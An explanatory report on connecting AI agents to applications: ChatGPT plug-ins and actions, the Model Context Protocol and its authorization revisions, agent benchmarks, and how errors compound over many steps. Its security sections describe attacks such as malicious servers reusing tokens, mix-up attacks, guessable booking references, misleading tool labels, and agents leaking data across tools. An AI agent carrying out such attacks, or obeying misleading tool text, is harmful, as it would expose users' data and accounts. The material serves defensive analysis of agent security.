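OpenAI stopped letting users start new conversations with plug-ins on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on the company's forum. The main reason was low adoption. The store had just over 1,000 plug-ins by then, but users had made hundreds of thousands of GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT launched in November 2023. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said plug-ins "don't have product market fit". Anyone could make a GPT without writing code, but several developers complained that plug-ins were more capable. Gizmodo suggested that security problems may also have contributed to the decision.

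OpenAI discontinued plug-ins but kept their method in GPTs, which could have "actions" that also worked from an OpenAPI description. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI as claiming "full feature parity". OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains how a builder pastes in or imports the description, then chooses no sign-in, an API key or OAuth.

OpenAI is now phasing out actions as well. It plans to retire custom GPTs, with a standard date of 11 December 2026 for the business workspaces it is moving first, and advises people who built them to switch to what it again calls plugins. *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026) dates the return of the word to July 2026. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes the new plugins as packages that can combine written instructions with connected apps. They can include tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the shared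 standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Custom actions don't transfer to the new plugins automatically, so a builder has to set up and test a replacement.

Zapier, whose service links thousands of business applications, made one of the first twelve plug-ins. It later offered "AI Actions" for GPTs but has stopped developing them, and it now directs users to a Model Context Protocol service that covers more than 9,000 apps. With a plug-in, the agent's developer doesn't have to write code for each application, but the application's owner still has to adapt when agent companies change formats.

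### Whether the method works with any web API

This method depends on more than one condition, though some descriptions make it sound universal. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues write that for a language model, a known API is "just another language to learn", but somebody has to make the API known to the model. Willison said that the developer supplies the two descriptions and the model "figures out everything else", though he also called the process deceptively complicated.

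These integrations need an accurate description of the API. BYU's guide *Creating OpenAPI Schemas for Custom GPTs* tells readers to find the API's documentation and then ask a specialised GPT to turn it into an OpenAPI description. For complicated APIs, it recommends describing only the functions that the custom GPT will use. Using a GPT to draft the description is much quicker than writing it by hand, but if the documentation is poor, the description probably will be too.

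An API can be listed in a catalogue with a description and still not work. For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish them, and found that some weren't well maintained and returned errors. After filtering for quality and reliability, they kept 16,464, or 31%. The share would probably be higher among large companies' APIs, since RapidAPI includes many small services.

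An API's description can specify how to sign in, but it can't create an account. An OAuth action in a GPT needs sign-in addresses, a list of scopes, and a client ID and secret, which the builder usually gets by registering with the service. Qin and colleagues largely avoided this problem because a single RapidAPI key gives access to the whole marketplace. Their results therefore show how well models use APIs they can already access.

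The reply also has to fit in the context window. Willison found that ChatGPT sometimes invented answers even after looking them up in his database, apparently when a query returned a lot of text, such as a full tutorial. He suspected that ChatGPT cut the text to fit and the model then made up the missing part. He called this an extremely serious problem for a tool that queries databases. A custom integration can shorten or split a long result before the model sees it, but a plug-in that passes on the raw reply relies on the API to keep it short.

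Actions had trouble with results in 2026 too. In *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a user published a small test API and reported that a GPT didn't reuse the API's reply after the user's next message. In *Actions in Custom GPT 5.5 not working*, another user described similar trouble with an Airtable workflow that had run successfully 44 times with the same description and credentials. Several users linked the failures to the arrival of GPT-5.6, though the user who published the test noted that the timing didn't prove the cause. These few complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that Rickard's theory about changes of model was too optimistic, since the product around the model also affects what happens to a reply.

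#### Choosing the right API

Even with a good description and a short reply, the model has to pick a suitable API and fill in the arguments correctly. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,645 APIs from three online collections of machine-learning models. The system received a request, such as turning recorded speech into text, and had to write the line of code that loads a suitable model. GPT-4 generated ten requests for each API.

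Many different calls can satisfy one request, so the team compared the structure of the generated code with the calls in its database. A call counted as correct if it matched the API that the request was based on, as an error if it used a different real API, and as a hallucination if it matched nothing in the database. The team also made its own model, Gorilla, by training a small open model from Meta on thousands of example requests with the correct calls. The table gives the percentages for two of the collections when the models had no documentation.

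| Model | Torch Hub, correct | Torch Hub, invented | TensorFlow Hub, correct | TensorFlow Hub, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2023) | 18.8 | 65.6 | 9.2 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| Gorilla | 59.1 | 7.0 | 83.8 | 5.4 |

GPT-4 invented almost four out of five of its calls for TensorFlow Hub. But these figures measure what the models remembered, and a plug-in puts the documentation in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to remember it. The figures also overstate how well Gorilla handles unfamiliar APIs. The team held back some of the requests for testing, but apparently not whole APIs, so Gorilla had probably seen most of the right answers in training, paired with differently worded requests.

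Documentation helped Gorilla only if it was relevant, and a wrong page could be worse than none. When the team took the version trained without documents and added the page that a search program judged most relevant, scores fell by 21.5% on Torch Hub and 47.6% on Hugging Face. This matters for an agent with hundreds of plug-ins, which has to search for the right description before it can read it. Training with documents in the prompt worked better, and Gorilla could then follow changes in the documentation without retraining. This is an advantage over custom code, which a developer has to edit when an API changes.

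Unlike Patil and colleagues, who checked the text of the calls without running them, Qin and colleagues ran theirs. They had ChatGPT write requests for groups of RapidAPI's APIs, some needing one tool and others several, and then try to fulfil them by calling the real services, which took 469,585 calls. The team kept 126,486 requests with successful solutions and used them to train ToolLLaMA, another small model based on Meta's.

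The usual ReAct method, which follows a single chain of thoughts and actions, often got stuck repeatedly calling an API incorrectly. Qin and colleagues let the model abandon a path. The program then returned to an earlier step, showed the model what it had already tried and prompted it to try something different. This method completed complex requests that ReAct couldn't. It suits searches and lookups better than purchases, because going back to an earlier step doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

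ToolLLaMA performed about as well as ChatGPT and slightly worse than GPT-4 when given only the documentation of APIs it had never seen. It also matched Gorilla on Gorilla's own test without having trained on any of the APIs in that test. This is the best evidence from the period that a model can use an unfamiliar API by reading about it. However, ChatGPT wrote the requests, supplied the example solutions and judged the results, agreeing with human judges 87.1% of the time on whether a request had succeeded. It also wrote the requests to suit APIs the team already had, whereas real users may want something no API provides.

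Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how often an agent chooses the wrong API today. Van Duijn and colleagues describe connecting a model to a known API as easy. Their survey also includes EasyTool, a 2024 method for turning tool documentation into structured, uniform instructions, which suggests that the original documentation was often hard for models to use. A better model will choose more accurately and recover from more mistakes in a description, but it still can't sign in to a service without an account, or find out that a price is in pence if the owner never wrote that down.

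### Agents that operate a screen

Many applications have no public API, or have one that leaves out much of what people can do on the website. An agent can use these applications as a person does. The harness takes a screenshot and gives it to a model that can read images. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing a name, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. The loop is the same as for any other agent, with the mouse and keyboard as the tools.

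In 2023, OpenAI's web browser plug-in could fetch pages and read their text, but as a precaution it couldn't submit forms, which ruled out most purchases and account changes. By June 2026, the company was selling a feature called Computer Use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) describes Record & Replay, an addition for Mac computers. A user demonstrates a task once, and the software turns the recording into a skill, a package of written instructions that an agent can follow later. OpenAI recommends it for stable, repeatable work that is easier to show than to describe, and advises users to keep secrets and sensitive data out of the recordings.

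An agent that operates a screen needs no API description and no agreement with the application's owner, but it takes more steps. If Station Bikes had only a website, the agent would have to open the page, close a cookie notice, find the station in a menu, pick a date from a calendar and read the prices from a picture. Each step requires another call to the model with another image to process, and a redesign of the page can make recorded instructions out of date.

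Access is also harder to limit through a browser. A developer can request an OAuth token that only reads a calendar, but an agent using the calendar's website in a signed-in browser can reach every button its user can, including the one that deletes the account. Some applications now offer an option between the two. OpenAI's desktop app, for example, has "site tools", which let ChatGPT use actions that an open web page provides, so the page's owner decides which actions to offer.

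### Who examines the connection

A developer who writes a custom integration almost always learns how the application behaves, because they have to read the documentation, choose the scopes, find out what the errors mean and look at real replies. This work is not a security review, but it reveals problems. While building the mechanism that sent the model's requests, MarcoCardoso discovered that the model could contact any server. Willison discovered the invented answers while testing his own plug-in. A person who only switched on Willison's plug-in in ChatGPT would have seen its name and the label "unverified".

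The benefit of custom work is limited. Developers mostly look for what makes an integration work, and may never ask how someone could misuse it. Only the developer learns from the work, but everyone who installs the integration relies on it. Custom code can also do harm that a description can't. AutoGPT's platform loads every block file in its folder when it starts, and some of the code in a file can run then, before anyone has used the block. By contrast, a plug-in's code stays on its owner's server and the agent receives only text, although that text can mislead a model.

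Others can examine a plug-in even if the agent's developer doesn't. The editor for GPT actions checks that an OpenAPI description is valid, which catches a missing field but not a false statement. Administrators can restrict actions to approved domains. For its new plugins, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* refer to a process of submission, review and approval before publication. Some plugins carry a badge showing that OpenAI has reviewed them for quality, reliability and usefulness, but OpenAI warns that the badge doesn't replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review. A developer who spends weeks programming a connection to an application examines the application along the way, but when connecting takes a few clicks, someone has to decide to examine it separately.

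| | Custom integration | Plug-in that reads an API's description | Agent that operates a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A developer, for each application and agent program | Whoever writes the description, usually the API's owner; someone also arranges sign-in | The model, at each step; sometimes a user records an example |
| What it covers | The operations that a developer has written | The operations in the description | Anything the signed-in user can do on the screen |
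| What breaks it | API changes and faults in the code | Wrong descriptions, long replies, a poor choice of API, and changes to the agent product | Redesigned pages, unexpected notices and misread images |
| Who has looked at it before use | The developer, and sometimes a reviewer | Perhaps only the API's owner, unless a store or an administrator reviews it | Often only the user, who knows the application but not what the agent will do in it |

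## The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools. As with an OpenAPI plug-in, the model learns about each tool from a description, but a program called an MCP server provides the description and carries out the calls. A server can run on the user's computer, so an agent can also use MCP to reach local files and other things that have no web API.

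### One protocol instead of 200 integrations

Suppose users want each of five agent programs to work with each of 40 applications. Without MCP, developers have to write a custom integration for each pair, or 5 × 40 = 200 integrations. With MCP, the developers of each agent program implement the protocol once, and somebody writes one server for each application, which makes 5 + 40 = 45 implementations. In general, *m* agent programs and *n* applications need *mn* custom integrations or *m* + *n* implementations of MCP.

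A sixth agent program would need either 40 more custom integrations or one more implementation of MCP. But if only one agent program used the protocol, it would save no work, since connecting that program to 40 applications would take 40 custom integrations or 41 implementations of MCP. The standard saves work when several companies adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), MCP was partly inspired by the Language Server Protocol, which does a similar job for code editors and programming languages.

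The figure of 45 leaves out some of the work. Writing a server takes about as much effort as writing a custom integration, because the developer still has to sign in to the application, explain its errors and shorten long results. MCP lets every agent program share that code and its descriptions, but not the credentials and permissions. A business that uses all five agents with all 40 applications still has 200 agent-application pairs, and each may need different limits.

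Many companies had adopted MCP by July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for building clients and servers. That was four times the figure at the start of the year. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers put the total for the four main kits at close to half a billion. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system that rebuilds a program every night may download the kit each time. Anthropic also lists over 950 servers in its own directory, which it says millions of people use every day. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, gives a more direct measure in the maintainers' announcement, where it says agents make nearly 20% of all its monthly interactive queries.

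### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works with, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it contains the agent's harness. For each server, the host creates a client, which exchanges messages only with that server. If the traveller from York connects her assistant to the railway, her calendar and Station Bikes, the assistant is one host with three clients. The servers' messages stay separate on the way to the host, but all three servers' replies may end up in the same context window.

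A server can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a separate program on the user's computer and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs elsewhere and communicates over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Besides the tools that let an agent act, servers can offer documents and ready-made prompts.

### Listing and calling a tool

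Suppose Station Bikes replaces its old plug-in with an MCP server. The client begins by asking which tools the server has. Leaving out message numbers, the protocol version and other labels, the request is:

```
{"method": "tools/list"}
```

The server returns a list with one entry:

```
{"tools": [{
  "name": "find_bikes",
  "description": "Lists bicycles free to hire at a railway
      station on one day. Prices are in pence per day.",
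  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "station": {"type": "string",
                  "description": "Three-letter code, e.g. KGX"},
      "date":    {"type": "string",
                  "description": "Day of hire, YYYY-MM-DD"}
    },
    "required": ["station", "date"]
  }
}]}
```

The name identifies the tool within this server, and the model uses the description and input schema to decide when and how to call it. In the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, a tool entry had only these three fields. An entry can now also include a title and icons for the user, a schema for the output, and annotations that describe how the tool behaves.

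The host puts the entry in the model's context window along with the traveller's question. The model chooses the tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_bikes",
            "arguments": {"station": "KGX",
                          "date": "2026-12-11"}}}
```

The server looks up the bicycles in the company's database and returns a result:

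```
{"content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "57: electric, 1800. 41: folding, 900."}],
 "isError": false}
```

The host adds the text to the context window, and the loop continues. If the model had asked for a date in the past, "isError" would be true and the text would explain the problem. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends passing such errors to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again. Calling a tool that doesn't exist produces a different type of error, which the model is less likely to be able to fix.

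A server can also request more information before it finishes a call. It returns a result marked "input required" that contains a question. The client gets an answer and repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project before a tool creates it.

The list of tools can change while the agent is in use. If Station Bikes adds a booking tool, every connected agent can find it the next time its client requests the list, and nobody has to update the agent programs. A server may also show different tools to different users, such as listing the booking tool only for people who have authorized payments. In the latest version of the protocol, the server specifies how long the client may keep a copy of each list. Servers should return the tools in the same order each time, which helps with prompt caching.

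### How the revisions changed proof of identity

All four revisions of MCP since the original version have changed how agents prove that they may use a server. The revisions use OAuth, in which an authorization server handles the user's sign-in and issues the token that the agent program sends with its requests.

The original version of November 2024 had no authorization framework. That mattered less for local servers, which already run under the user's own account. The March 2025 version added "a comprehensive authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1", according to the change log quoted in IntuitionLabs (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made this framework optional and applied it only to connections over HTTP. Local servers were to get their credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

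A token might still work on more than one server. Suppose a company's calendar and payroll servers accept tokens from the same authorization server. An attacker who controls the calendar server could take the token an employee's agent sends and present it to the payroll server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change log for June 2025 requires clients to name the server they want a token for, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining tokens for other services.

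Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) currently requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The server also must not forward the agent's token to an API behind it, and must get a separate one instead. The authorization server must support these server-specific tokens. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, says that the client's naming of the server and the server's check of the token are both still widely omitted.

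The November 2025 revision addressed how agent programs register with authorization servers. Under OAuth, an agent program normally needs an identity that the authorization server recognises. If each of the 40 applications had its own authorization server, the five agent programs would need 200 registrations, the same multiplication that MCP was supposed to avoid. Earlier versions allowed programs to register themselves automatically. The Model Context Protocol (2025) change log for November recommends a different method, in which each agent program's developer publishes a file at a web address and uses that address as the program's identity. The file contains the program's name and the addresses to which an authorization server may send the user after sign-in. Any authorization server can fetch the file, so the five programs need five files instead of 200 registrations.

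This method is weaker for programs on a user's own computer. After sign-in, the user returns to "localhost", a name every computer uses for itself, so another program on the same machine can pretend to be the agent. The specification states that the file can't prevent this and recommends an extra warning to the user.

The July 2026 revision removed sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log. Previously, a server could give a client a session identifier, which the client then sent with each message. Each request now contains what the server needs to process it, so a company can run many copies of its server and let any of them answer. Removing sessions also improved security. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri note in *The New MCP Specification* that attackers who obtained a session identifier could impersonate its user.

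The same revision tightened the checks on who issued a token. In a mix-up attack, an attacker runs one of the authorization servers that a client uses and tricks the client into sending that server a sign-in code or token issued by a legitimate one. An authorization server should now include its identity in its response, and the client must compare this with the identity it expected before exchanging the code for a token. The client can't make this comparison if the response doesn't include an identity. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. The revision also deprecates automatic registration, which won't be removed for at least twelve months.

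The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization text of November 2025 already required PKCE, a one-time secret that stops someone who intercepts a sign-in code from using it. Zavodchik and colleagues, who work at the security company Akamai, therefore give the July 2026 revision too much credit when they list this requirement among its improvements. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the July changes as clarifications of how established OAuth practices apply to MCP, and describes none of them as a new concept.

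### What the protocol leaves to its users

All of this helps control which requests a server accepts, but it doesn't show the user whether the server can be trusted with them. A valid token shows that somebody allowed this client to use that server. The token would still be valid if "find_bikes" also recorded the traveller's plans and the server's operator sold them to an advertiser. The client receives only the result, which would look the same.

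The protocol also cannot ensure that the traveller has consented to a tool call. A server receives the same "tools/call" message whether the traveller approved that call, approved everything last week or was never asked. The current Model Context Protocol overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and leaves developers to build consent and access controls.

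The specification's wording lets developers build a host that never asks its user anything and still follows the binding rules on tool calls. Words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" have their technical meanings only when they are in capitals. The overview's principle that hosts must obtain consent before calling any tool uses a lower-case "must". Under the detailed rules for tools, a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a call, which makes this a recommendation.

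Authorization is still optional for remote servers too. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports a May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues that found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% (about 3,200) offered tools without requiring authentication. The percentage doesn't show how many were dangerous, because a tool that reads a company's customer records needs a sign-in but a public train timetable doesn't.

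For local servers, the main question is whether to run the program at all. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes that a malicious local server can execute any code once the host has started it. The maintainers don't count this as a vulnerability in MCP. They warn that their code for connecting to local servers doesn't restrict what those servers can reach, as a sandbox would, so anyone who wants that protection has to add it.

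Even a server's identity can be uncertain. Two servers can have the name "Station Bikes" and offer a tool called "find_bikes", since the protocol doesn't guarantee unique server names. The host should add its own label to tell their tools apart. The Model Context Protocol project's security group has taken on the problem of verifying a server's identity before a client calls it. A solution would help the traveller avoid an impostor, but she would still have to decide whether to trust the real company.

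### Why the maintainers leave these choices to developers

The maintainers' reasons are clearest in their discussion of the proposal for annotations. These labels let a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to interact with the outside world. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers entirely. The maintainers settled on calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

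In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. They therefore recommend sandboxes and network controls for anything that needs a guarantee. They also point out that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session, which the tool's labels can't describe.

They also had practical reasons. Optional annotations made servers easier to write, although many servers now have none. Users also want different things. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmation requests a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than MCP has. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their labels, unlike someone who has installed an unknown server from the internet.

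To compensate for missing labels, a client is supposed to assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes. But clients vary in how strictly they follow this rule, as the maintainers admit, and most trust a server simply because the user installed it. No client lets users filter tools by their labels. The closest equivalent in use is a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users turn on.

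Critics object that too much now depends on each developer getting security right. Zavodchik and colleagues argue that the July 2026 revision made this worse even as it removed older risks. Without sessions, a server that needs to remember an unfinished booking can give the client a reference, which the model includes in its next call. If Station Bikes numbers its bookings in order, someone with booking 1042 could try 1043 and change another customer's hire. The specification recommends making references hard to guess and checking on every call that the caller is allowed to use them, but it presents this as guidance for designing tools, not as a binding rule.

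Akamai sells products to deal with such problems, so it has an interest in stressing them, but the specification's wording supports this criticism. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) adds that the servers developers build are more exposed than the protocol itself. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) goes further and calls for changes that begin with the protocol's design.

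The maintainers are right that no message format can prove a tool is honest. This is a weaker reason to leave authorization optional, because a client can easily check whether a server requires a token. Requiring a token everywhere would burden harmless services such as the public timetable. A narrower rule could require clients to refuse any tool without a read-only label if its server has no sign-in. This would catch developers who forgot about security, but a dishonest developer could add the label to get around it.

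## What many tools make possible and how often the work succeeds

Connecting an agent to another application can now take only a few clicks, so one agent can have many tools. It can then do jobs that involve several applications. These jobs are longer, with more steps that can go wrong, and having more tools gives the model more chances to confuse one with another.

### How tools combine

The traveller from York now has to arrange a night in London for herself and eleven colleagues. Their names and the budget are in a spreadsheet. An agent with only a web search tool can list hotels, but it can't look up how many rooms she needs or what she can spend. With only a spreadsheet tool, it can look those up but can't find a hotel. With only an email tool, it could write to hotels, but she would have to tell it which ones and what to ask.

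An agent with all three tools can do the whole job. It reads the spreadsheet and finds twelve names and a limit of £110 a night. It searches for hotels near King's Cross, adds their prices to the spreadsheet, and emails the three cheapest to ask for a group rate. When the hotels reply, it updates the prices and tells her the result.

The agent can use the spreadsheet and the search engine together without code that connects them, because each tool returns its result to the context window, and the model can use anything there as input for the next call. Ten tools form 90 ordered pairs (10 × 9) in which one tool's result could become the other's input. A programmer would have to build each of those links separately, but an agent needs only the ten tools. MCP reduces the work of connecting agents to applications.

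The number of combinations also makes agents hard to test. Ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls (10⁵), so a developer who has tested each tool separately has covered very few of the ways an agent might use them. Some combinations also create risks that the separate tools don't. Suppose the spreadsheet contains the colleagues' phone numbers. An agent that can only read the spreadsheet can't send the numbers to anyone, and an agent that can only send email can't access them, but an agent with both tools could email them to a hotel.

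### Two jobs from 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs, in July 2026. The newsletter firesidealpha reports in *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch* that, in one demonstration, the agent turned a folder of team documents and three browser tabs into a slide deck in about 90 seconds. A person would have had to open the documents, compare them with the web pages and copy the relevant parts into slides. The newsletter also notes that OpenAI was demonstrating its own product. A demonstration shows that an agent can do a job once, with material the presenters chose. We can't tell from it how often the agent would succeed with someone else's folder, or whether the slides were accurate.

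There is better evidence on how well AI can find a kindergarten for a child whose family has moved. This task is part of OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark from November 2026 that measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) explains that the agent has to consider location, cost, the journey and the family's needs, and register the child, rather than just list nearby kindergartens. Tasks of this kind may require a model to read earlier conversations, browse websites and combine what it finds. The score for the kindergarten task was 93.1%.

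### Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that offer this kind of help to the general public. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. Each Dot has its own browser and cloud computer, so it can keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. A Dot can monitor a project and either suggest the next step or carry it out. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that users can reach a Dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and that OpenAI plans to add text messages.

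A Dot's abilities depend on the accounts its user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, gives the examples of browsing the web, sending email and making purchases. A Dot with access to a calendar can find a free evening for a dinner. If it can also use the user's email and a supermarket account, it can invite the guests and order the food. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, so the user's protection depends partly on which actions OpenAI classes as sensitive.

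Muse and Dots can both access emails, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). Logins give the broadest access, because an agent that can sign in to a website as its user may be able to do anything there that the user can.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported. That figure counts sign-ups, so it doesn't show how many people still use Muse, which other accounts they connected to it, or whether they let it spend money.

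At first, individual subscribers needed a $100-a-month plan to use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and made them available in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Cost had been the main obstacle, since an agent that works all day needs a lot of computing power. OpenAI reduced the cost by sending some tasks to cheaper models. Forlini reports that on harder everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra, which powered Dots at their launch. Because the model behind a Dot can change from task to task, a test score for GPT-6 Astra doesn't necessarily apply to everything a Dot does.

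### How often agents finish the work

OpenAI chose the 169 tasks in its LifeVal benchmark by consulting surveys of how people spend their time and asking 3,995 people what they would most like an AI assistant to help with. A model attempts each task several times, and its score is the average reward over all attempts, with every task counting equally. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, GPT-5.6 scored 80.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%, according to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026). OpenAI notes on its chart that GPT-5.6 gives similar results to GPT-6 Astra for about half the estimated cost.

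An average score of 80.6% doesn't necessarily mean that four attempts in five succeeded, because an unfinished task may earn part of the reward. The examples OpenAI chose to publish include the kindergarten task, organising flood volunteers (98.0%) and planning meals for a parent with diabetes (90.4%). All three scored well above the average, so they aren't typical of the benchmark. OpenAI hasn't published the full list of tasks or the scoring method, and it used LifeVal over the past year to decide what to improve. The scores are therefore good evidence that the models got better at these 169 tasks, but weaker evidence of how well a Dot will do the jobs a particular user gives it.

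Leading models score much lower on some business tasks. On a test of business automation, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Extra computation doesn't always help. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept, Fable 5.2 scored lower at its highest setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the next setting down.

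#### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. A project counts as a success only if the agent's result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Under this strict standard, a nearly finished project counts the same as an empty folder, even though a client might be happy to pay for the nearly finished work.

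The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, about 16 times the earlier figure, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Few AI measures that test whole pieces of paid work have improved so much in a year. Still, a client who gave every project to the best agent would get work below the professional standard more than half the time.

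The choice of model also makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, and it costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, so many users will have an agent that meets the index's standard on about one project in five. The index measures only the finished work, so an agent could score well on a design even if it sent the client's files to the wrong person while making it.

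#### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well agents do the work that its researchers give them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and counted those that agents completed without human intervention. The results below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

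| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and almost tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models might not account for the whole increase. A researcher who learns that agents are bad at a certain job will stop assigning it, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The rate can also fall if researchers become more ambitious and assign harder tasks.

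Success rates also varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% when writing code to run finished models for users. The 46% average is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do either type of task.

Agents can do considerably more with human help. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under human direction. Over the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's researchers can recognise when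 an agent has gone wrong and know how to redirect it. But a Dot that arranges a family's travel overnight may have nobody watching, and its user may not notice that a hotel booking is missing until the family arrives.

### How small errors add up

In July, OpenAI (2026) described the challenge for businesses as making agents reliable enough for high-value work, now that agents have shown they can work at all. Reliability is difficult because long jobs give an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the job needs all *n* steps, the agent completes it with probability

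*pⁿ*.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has a chance of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of completing a 50-step job. At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

To complete nine out of ten 50-step jobs, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step, or one error in every 475 steps.

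An agent can also improve its chances by finding and correcting its mistakes. If it repairs a share *r* of its errors, the probability that a step ends well rises from *p* to

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

With *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. An agent that makes an error in one step out of 20 but repairs 80% of its errors does as well as one that makes an error in one step out of 100, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. The agent's loop makes such repairs possible. If the agent types a hotel's price into the wrong row, it can read the spreadsheet again and move the price. But it can't take back an email, and a cancelled booking may still cost money, so checks are most useful just before steps like these.

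#### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but in real agents they often aren't. AutoGPT sent its subtraction to the wrong command eight times in a row because the model had misunderstood the command. If each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of being right, this would have happened in only one run out of 256. An agent may therefore repair far fewer than 80% of its errors when the model that made the mistake also checks the work.

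An early error can also make later steps look correct. If the agent in the hotel job reads "twelve" as "two", it may find a good hotel for two people, negotiate a fair price and send a polite confirmation. Someone who checked only whether each step followed from the last would find just one mistake, at the beginning. It is better to compare the final booking with the original spreadsheet.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If 49 steps of a job always succeed and one, such as getting past an unusual payment page, fails half the time, the agent completes the job 50% of the time. The formula predicts 61%, because it uses the average success rate of 99% per step. Only making the hard step more reliable would raise the completion rate.

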